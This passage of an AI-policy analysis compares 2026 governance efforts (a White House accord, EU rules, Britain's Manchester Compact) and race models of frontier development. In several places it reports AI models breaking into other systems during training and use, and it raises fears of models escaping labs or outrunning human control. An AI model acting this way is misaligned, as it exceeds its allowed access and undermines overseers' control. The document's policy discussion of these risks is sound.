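Other critics accepted the danger but distrusted Amodei. The media scholar Dave Karpf agreed that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. An agreement among the leading companies could protect their lead as well as the public. A government could reduce that risk by setting the pace itself, but it would need a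 law or at least a regulator that the companies did not choose.

### Von der Leyen's speech

Four days after Amodei's essay, Ursula von der Leyen called on Europe to "pace the frontier" in her annual State of the Union address in Strasbourg. She promised to bring the major AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could support their efforts, but did not give a date or name any companies. She relied heavily on the executives' warnings, saying, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

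She also lowered Europe's ambitions. In 2025 the Commission had described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. She now said Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it, according to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). This makes pacing easier to support. A government that expects to buy the best models loses less from a delay than one whose companies are racing to build them. Slower progress at the frontier would also give Mistral some time to catch up.

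Von der Leyen promised closer work with "like-minded partners like Canada, the United Kingdom and others" on evaluating models, verifying claims about them, early warning and security. She did not name the United States among them. According to the Commission's summary of her *State of the Union Address 2026*, Mark Carney was in Strasbourg for the speech, in which she proposed making Canada an "associate member" of the EU. These plans could help the allies test models better, but would not give them access to American models.

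Reactions in Brussels were mixed. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's phrase copied almost word for word. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had worked with the industry to loosen digital rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed her directness but wanted clear red lines and an explanation of what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control.

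Uuk's last point matters most because the Commission could already take a model off the European market but could not stop a company from training a stronger one in California. If the companies refused to slow down, von der Leyen would need Washington's help, and American officials were arguing that a slowdown could give China an advantage.

### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had chosen "super intelligence" as his government's new name for AI, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order from the same day that replaces the old term. The accord therefore covers AI already in use as well as any future AI that is more intelligent than people.

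The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not break into other systems in unintended ways.
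2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The wording about break-ins followed the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. By September, Anthropic's total had reached four incidents, and Meta had disclosed one.

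Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord created no legal duties but included a statement that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense.

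It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after a meeting with the companies. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
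| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

A company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract on December 31, because there is no date by which the auditor must finish. The published commitments also don't define how strict a minimum standard has to be. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, but unless they do so by the end of January, the six companies may each start with different standards.

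### How the accord compares with European law

The accord and the EU's rules for the most capable models set similar expectations for a careful company, but they differ much more in what happens afterwards.

| | White House accord | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | The Act is binding; following the code is one way to comply |
| Who checks | An internal team, and an auditor the company hires | The company, normally with independent evaluators; the AI Office can also test the model itself |
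| Who sees the results | A committee of the company's board | The AI Office |
| What happens on failure | The committee should make sure the company fixes the problem | The Commission can order changes, take the model off the EU market and fine the company |
| Foreign governments | No role | No say in decisions, but the Commission may share information with some foreign regulators |

Suppose an auditor finds in February that a company's monitoring missed an agent breaking into a supplier's network. Under the accord, the auditor would tell the board committee, which should get the monitoring repaired. If the company released its next model anyway, it would break a promise but no federal rule. In Europe, the company might have to report the break-in to the AI Office as a serious incident, and officials could demand the evidence and order a remedy.

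The board committee is a weak point. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors, so a committee would find it hard to delay a model against his wishes. Directors elsewhere are more independent, but they still answer to shareholders, who may lose money from a delay.

The accord's controls apply during training, when many of the known break-ins happened. European law may not cover that stage, because companies can argue that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. The accord's six companies include Meta, which refused to sign the European code, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which signed it.

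Allied governments get very little from the accord. France and Japan, for example, have no right to an auditor's findings, even about a model their hospitals use every day. By contrast, Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that follows up the accord, so allied safety institutes will probably learn as little from the task force as from the NSA's tests.

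The American government may learn more from the voluntary reviews that Trump ordered on 2 June, but their rules were confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), American advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the rules. Without them, allies can't tell whether Washington tests for the dangers they worry about or only for its own concerns.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

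On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, outlining a proposed American law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported his warning that people should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. Two months earlier he had signed an accord that relied on self-regulation, although he could reasonably regard the accord as a first step.

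He wanted the law to have five parts: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The law would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, so that evaluators could look for problems the model might pass on. Anthropic said it had already begun working with embedded evaluators.

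Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported that Trump adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Sacks had long opposed such laws, and in the spring he had called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America", CGTN (2026) reported.

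The charge has some merit for the audits and risk assessments, which small competitors would find harder to afford. It applies less well to the speed limit, because a 90-day wait most hurts the company with the strongest model, whose competitors can use the time to catch up. In late 2026 that company was quite possibly Anthropic.

Karpf and Sacks both suspected Amodei of seeking influence over the rules his own company would have to follow. Sacks wanted fewer rules, while Karpf thought that a handful of unregulated companies racing for customers was the worst possible arrangement. Critics on either side could test Amodei's sincerity by proposing a version of the law that Anthropic had no part in writing.

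Congress may become more interested in AI legislation. The Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a law that addresses voters' fears about AI. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, including many Republicans. An American law on pacing in 2027 still seems unlikely unless Trump changes his mind, either on his own or because of another serious incident.

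### The EU leaders in Dublin

The EU's heads of government discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November with Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton. Mensch runs Mistral, which needs money and customers to compete with American companies. Hinton helped to invent modern AI and now warns that people may lose control of it. According to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026), the leaders and their guests talked about how Europe could build an AI industry and make sure that companies develop the technology responsibly.

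These aims are compatible as long as pacing applies only to the strongest models, which Europeans do not make. They would conflict if Mistral reached the frontier, because France would then have to ask its own leading AI company to wait. Germany and Italy have no comparable company, so they would give up less by accepting pacing. Because all three countries leave supervision of model developers to the Commission, von der Leyen's speech is probably the best guide to a common European position, but it did not commit President Macron or Chancellor Merz to any particular limit.

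### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had been looking for a role between these camps since at least September. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that month that he wanted Britain to act as an honest broker of a global agreement. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and the group's members include both China and the United States.

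Burnham gave more detail to a committee of the House of Commons on 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay came out. He named his proposed agreement the Manchester Compact, after the city region where he had been mayor. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
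- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham had asked his experts how urgent this was. In a letter of 29 November, the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute told him there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always does what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. Anthropic estimated that AI already led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August. Burnham told the committee that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI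 could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Nobody yet knows, therefore, how to meet the first guardrail with certainty. If governments took it literally, they could not allow companies to release any frontier model. They would more likely turn it into a standard of reasonable effort, and whether the compact changed anything would depend on how strict that standard was. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December.

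Burnham also offered other countries the institute's help with testing. This may be the most useful part of his plan for Canada, Japan or France, because it does not need every G20 member to agree. But the offer depends on the cooperation of American companies, since the institute has no right to access their models. In late November Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and asked the companies to be transparent.

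At home, he announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. The latest budget had added £500 million to test frontier models, strengthen cyber defence and protect schools, hospitals and councils. A cybersecurity bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours but would not require OpenAI to test its models.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wants international safeguards before a law for model developers, although a parliamentary committee had called for an AI bill in September. Ministers have a fair reason to wait, because British law has limited power over American companies, and rules that Parliament passes in the spring might conflict with ones the G20 agrees in the autumn. But a short bill giving the AI Security Institute a right to test frontier models before they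 are sold in Britain would fit any international agreement Burnham is likely to get. It would also strengthen his position when he asks other governments for independent checks, which he cannot currently require himself.

### What Britain and the United States can do as chairs in 2027

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the G20 presidency in this way but warns that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, cites two further obstacles, disagreements within the British government and a very tight timetable.

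The G20 had already adopted a different approach. On 2 September its ministers, including those from the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan, unanimously endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American text that discourages new AI regulators. The leaders were due to confirm it in Miami. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), from the same G20 meeting, opens with AI's promise for productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. Japan, whose AI law has no fines and created no new regulator for developers, did not have to change its policy to endorse the principles. The endorsement was rather awkward for the EU, which had given its AI Office enforcement powers a month earlier, and it shows how little a G20 text can bind anyone.

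Burnham can probably write a compact that Trump would sign. "Independent experts" could mean the auditors that American companies are hiring anyway, in which case Washington would not have to do anything new to meet the third guardrail. If he wants the experts to report to governments, or wants some of them to be foreign, he will face the objections the United States has raised against every international body with influence over its companies.

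China may be less of an obstacle than it appears. Amodei's essay mentions steps by the White House to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, announced during a Chinese state visit in September. A hotline would be a practical form of the incident reporting Burnham wants, though it would not limit what either country builds. It would be strange for Washington to have a formal channel for AI incidents with China but only informal ones with Japan and Germany.

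The United States will chair the G7 in the same year and could spend more time on AI exports or cybersecurity than on pacing. The other members cannot make it propose common limits. The accord would be the easiest American measure for them to adopt. G7 leaders could ask developers in every member country to have internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, which would bring Mistral and Cohere under the same voluntary promises as Google. This would be worthwhile if the leaders also agreed to let allied safety institutes read the audits.

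### Is the convergence real?

American policy changed in substance. Less than two years after Vance's speech in Paris, the White House was giving companies dates for hiring auditors. The Europeans had changed their position too, delaying some of their rules and no longer insisting that they needed a frontier model of their own.

The governments now agree fairly well that a careful developer monitors its models during training, lets outsiders check its work and fixes the problems they find. They had already agreed on much of this in the Hiroshima code of 2023. The later texts make the agreement more concrete by adding deadlines, auditors and a shared fear of AI that improves itself.

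Washington and its allies have not come much closer to agreeing on who may overrule a developer. The EU has given that power to a public authority. Trump has left it with company boards, except when his officials intervene without published rules, as they did in June. Burnham wants an international agreement before he asks Parliament for a law. Leaders also disagree about what "pacing" means. For Amodei it includes a legal waiting period, while for von der Leyen it has so far meant a meeting with the companies. Trump has accepted neither.

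The audits will give the first hard evidence. If an auditor finds a serious fault in 2027 and the company delays a profitable model because of it, the American system will have come close to what European law demands. If only the company's board sees the findings, outsiders will not know whether the company delayed anything, and allied governments will have to decide how far to trust audits whose results they cannot see.

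## Whether rivalry among allies makes AI less safe

A developer that fears losing a race may skip tests to finish sooner. Critics of European and Canadian AI projects worry that the projects add competitors to an already dangerous race, while supporters worry more about leaving the technology to one country. The added danger depends largely on how close the competitors are, and most allied developers are far behind the American ones.

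### The race to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. It has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks.
- *s* is a team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
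- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the losers get 1 − *e*, so at full enmity (*e* = 1) losing is as bad as a disaster.

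Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both know these values, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5. That gamble is worth almost 0.5 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. So the follower cuts its safety, and the leader has to respond.

The leader is secure only at a safety level of 0.6, the gap in capability divided by the enmity (0.3 ÷ 0.5). At that level, the follower gains nothing by overtaking, but the chance of disaster is 40 percent. With full enmity, it would be 70 percent. If enmity were 0.3 or less, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

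The next table applies the model's formulas to other cases, with µ set at 2.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team knows all of them | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more hostility make the race more dangerous. Knowing how close rivals are does too, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. However, extra teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

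When the teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two affects the winner's precautions. Adding a third team with a capability of 0.2 to the example above would not change those precautions. In 2026 the closest competitors at the frontier were American companies, so a French or Canadian laboratory far behind them would have given OpenAI and Anthropic little reason to hurry.

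### When the competitors are states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model to two states competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically important work. Each state either pauses or races, and a win by racing carries a 15 percent chance of disaster. The result depends on the gap between the states, how uncertain the technology is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how bad a disaster would be compared with the value of a safe win.

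In the model, a frontrunner with a moderate lead (0.3 on the model's scale) does best by pausing, whatever the other state does, when uncertainty is low (0.1) and the winner takes the whole prize. The laggard has about a 5 percent chance of winning if both pause and 18 percent if only it races. It will race unless it thinks a disaster would be at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". When the two states are nearly level, both may race, even if they know that doing so could end in disaster.

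Several of these assumptions fit China better than America's allies. Japan would lose some influence if an American company built superintelligence first, but it would probably share many of the benefits. If the winner's advantage were only 0.2, the laggard in the example would pause even if it assigned no extra harm to a disaster, because a safe loss would be worth 0.8 to it. The June export controls suggest that the winner's advantage among allies is above zero.

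The model also leaves out the money a state would spend on racing, so the only downside is the added danger. A state with a gap of 0.8 could raise its chance of winning from 0.03 to 0.15 percent by racing, and in the model even that gain is a reason to race. In practice, a finance ministry would have to spend tens of billions of euros for those odds. The model also treats each state as a single player, although in America it is mostly companies that decide how fast to go. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this last problem, along with the limit to two players and a single round.

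Other theorists disagree about whether fear of a disaster would stop states from racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe, because they lose so much by coming second. Katzke and Futerman (2024) instead see a "trust dilemma", in which each state would rather stop if it could be sure the other would too. Trust should be easier between the United States and Canada than between the United States and China, so the G7 is a sensible place to begin. But an agreement there would leave out China, the rival that American officials fear most.

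### What a 90-day wait would cost

Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor, which makes it possible to roughly quantify caution. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measure progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. They found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

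Three months without progress would therefore forgo growth by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8. A model's horizon would stay at 27 hours instead of reaching 48. The table shows how a lead would change if the American companies made no progress for 90 days while everyone else continued at the usual rate.

| American lead | Leader's horizon compared with the follower's, before the wait | After the wait |
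|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 9 months | 5.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 5.7 times |

Estimates of the lead over China vary. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a range of four to eight months, which comes from an AI Futures Project scenario and not from measurement. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that China may lag by up to nine months.

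Other analysts compare performance and find a smaller gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent by October, but China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in the result. These percentages do not convert into months, and they can shrink simply because the best models already answer most of the test questions correctly.

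Most published estimates of lag in months are for China, so Europe's lag has to be inferred. The last row of the table only illustrates what a one-year lag would mean. But the EU has so little computing power and so few leading models that it is surely further behind than China, and no European developer would overtake OpenAI during a 90-day wait.

A single wait would probably set a company back less than the table shows. The company could continue research with its older models, and followers also slow down when the leader stops, because they have less to copy. Gan assumes that a country six months behind would need twelve months to catch a leader that had halted completely. With the simplest version of his formula, the follower would close about 40 percent of the gap in capability during a three-month halt and need another nine months to close the rest.

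Repeated waits lose more time. A company that built two much stronger models in a year might wait six months in all, as long as many estimates of the whole American lead. Gan also finds that delaying the use of new models for research can raise the danger to the world, even as it lowers the danger from the leader's own models. The delay comes late in the race, when models are most dangerous, and lets a less careful follower catch up.

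Washington could reduce that drawback by making American models harder to copy. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers can do with their own computers, talent and data from what those developers gain through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation. They would tackle distillation first because they think it has a large effect and is relatively easy to fix. If they are right, better protection against copying would allow more time for safety work without making anyone else's models worse.

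### Can a single leader afford to be careful?

One argument for American dominance, made in 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that only a country with a comfortable lead can stop to fix a dangerous model. In a passage quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, he called an international safety treaty "fanciful". He thought the United States should build a lead and be able to give up part of it to work on safety.

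His view has some theoretical support. In Gan's calculations, two countries racing at full speed have an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for a year and keeps doing safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent, nearly as low as the 27 percent if both pause. These percentages depend on a pessimistic scenario, so their relative sizes are more useful than the levels. A leader has also been careful in practice, as Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026 and gave up revenue.

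But no single company held the American lead for long. Within five months Anthropic was asking its competitors to slow down together, which suggests it did not feel safe enough to slow down alone. Gan (2026) models three competing companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and estimates that they would take 18 months to go from automating the work of AI engineers to outperforming the best human scientists. Under a common rule designed to serve their joint interests, they would take 69 months. If just one company slows to that pace, the others slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit disappears.

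A national lead can therefore allow time for caution only if something restrains all the leading companies at once. Washington's reason for wanting the lead makes such restraint less likely, because officials who see AI as a race with China may want to keep every month of advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might even accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

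Supporters of American leadership can still reply that the United States could limit a handful of companies in its own territory with a single law. If France, Britain, Japan and Canada all had frontier developers, they would have to negotiate a common limit, and any of them could block it. This is a strong argument for concentrating frontier developers in the United States, and a federal law like the one Amodei has outlined would make it stronger. Until Congress passes such a law, the allies are being asked to accept that concentration without the limit that would justify it.

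### One government's changing policy

The opposite argument is that American dominance leaves everyone's safety to whoever governs in Washington. The end of Biden's reporting duties and the brief export controls of June 2026 showed how suddenly American policy can change. Chatham House also describes a national security directive of 5 June requiring American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A company with strict limits on military use could therefore lose government business to a less scrupulous competitor.

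*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, adds that secrecy makes such changes harder to judge. Outsiders can read the legal powers of the EU's AI Office, but the American threshold is classified. Without a common standard, each American company must negotiate with its government alone. A company that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk is in a poor position to refuse a government request, even one that is bad for safety.

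American officials could answer that every government changes its mind, as the EU did over high-risk AI and Britain did over its AI bill. Quick changes can also be improvements, as when the White House turned towards outside audits. Eight governments would probably have taken longer to agree on a similar change.

That is a good defence of American flexibility, but allied users bear more of the risk when Washington gets something wrong. A hospital in Osaka can ignore a bad British rule, but if the United States stops testing for a danger or cuts off a model, the hospital has no say in the decision and may have no other supplier.

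### Do national models add competitors?

Sovereign AI projects could make the race worse if they succeed, because they would add teams, and *Racing to the Precipice* finds that extra teams usually raise the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and they also reacted to their opponent's last move. The experiment was a game, and a laboratory director with employees, customers and a regulator may be more careful than its players.

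A shortage of computing power currently keeps most allies out of the dangerous part of the race. Gan calculates that a country six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of twelve if the leader halted. Europe could seriously reduce the time available for caution if its computing power ever came near American levels, but the seven planned gigafactories would not bring it close.

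Some allied projects aim to build frontier models, at least in name. RUSI reports that a British group including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". If the group skimped on safety, it would more likely produce a poor model than the world's first uncontrollable one. A poor model can still hurt its users, and a new laboratory with weak security gives thieves another target, but a national regulator could manage these ordinary risks.

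A national champion may do more damage to safety through politics. France resisted binding duties for model developers when it had Mistral to protect, while Ursula von der Leyen endorsed pacing in the same speech that lowered Europe's ambitions. Governments seem more willing to support limits that fall on other countries' companies, though two cases are weak evidence.

Defenders of the allied projects can reasonably argue that a model built only as a backup, in case allies lose access to American models, does not need to beat them, so its developer has no reason to race. Pooling efforts also helps. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them, and one joint Canadian and German developer is closer to that advice than seven national ones. The danger would grow if the politicians who funded a backup began to demand that it outperform its rivals.

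### Can allies check American claims?

Another reason for allies to build their own expertise is to check whether American companies and officials are telling them the truth. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a country can do this without a frontier developer of its own. A government that wants to check safety claims should therefore fund evaluators before a national champion.

Skilled evaluators may still not get the access they need, as the British institute reportedly found with Mythos 5.1. The EU has a legal right to examine models, but RUSI finds that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it, so a reluctant company can dispute how much access it should give.

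An alternative supplier would give the EU more leverage over American AI companies. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, but it would hesitate if the order stopped hospitals from working, and the company would know that. The threat would be believable if the hospitals could switch to a Mistral or Cohere model within a week. An alternative model could therefore help make American models safer even if it were less capable.

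Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information is an objection to this testing, because a British report showing that two companies are nearly level would give both a reason to hurry. In the table above, the risk with two hostile teams rises from zero to 42 percent as they learn each other's capability. But the zero-risk row assumes that neither team knows even its own capability. Frontier companies test themselves constantly and publish many of the results, so an institute adds little to what they already know about one another.

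Information also makes agreements possible. In Gan's illustrative game between two countries that have agreed to pause, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret breach in time is enough to deter it, provided the other country would really restart its own programme in response. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. The monitoring must also cost each country no more than that country gains from the pause. Allied institutes could supply some of the inspectors, and a foreign government might trust them to check American compliance more than it would trust American inspectors.

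### When different rules help and when they don't

G7 governments could learn from one another's AI rules, as American states sometimes learn from one another's laws. From December 2027, for example, recruitment software in France will have to meet the AI Act's requirements, while Britain will probably still rely on its existing regulators. Researchers could compare how often the software unfairly rejects good candidates in each country and how much compliance costs. If one country's approach fails, it will mostly harm job applicants in that country, and the government can adopt the other country's approach.

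Frontier models are much less suitable for this kind of experiment. If a model escapes from a laboratory in a country with weak rules, it can attack a company anywhere. A severe accident may be so rare that ten years without one would not show which rules were better. Governments can experiment more safely with ways of testing models, because they can compare the flaws each method finds before anyone gets hurt.

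Britain and the EU have already tried different ways of getting access to models. Britain's voluntary approach was faster with Mythos, but the EU's legal powers should be more dependable if the AI Office gets enough staff to use them.

Differences between countries' rules become harmful when a company can choose which rules to follow. That is difficult when a rule covers every product sold in a country, because a company that wants German customers must obey the rules that apply there, even if its offices are elsewhere. A company can more easily avoid a rule on training or internal use by moving the work abroad. So far there is little sign that frontier developers have moved to escape regulation. Several of the largest are based in California, which has one of the strictest American laws on frontier models.

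Companies have found it easier to lobby for weaker rules than to move. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thought that racing leads developers to lobby harder for deregulation and to set standards themselves. This is one person's opinion, but it fits Mistral's lobbying in 2023. A government that relaxes its rules to attract investment also gives companies an argument to use with other governments. US tariff threats have added to the pressure to weaken rules.

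A common minimum standard would limit this while leaving countries free to experiment with stricter rules. The G7 could agree that an independent party must test every frontier model and that governments must be told about serious incidents, then let each country decide whether a regulator, an auditor or a court enforces these requirements. Microsoft or Google could not avoid the standard by favouring one ally over another.

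Common testing rules would still not slow the race itself. In Gan's model of competing companies, requiring each company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, while a common limit on speed lowers it to 4 percent. The 75 percent and much else in the calculation are assumptions, but it is plausible that the research requirement helps less because a company that must do more safety work still gains by finishing before its competitors. Allied governments can write many of the testing rules themselves, but they need US cooperation to limit speed because nearly all the companies are in the United States.
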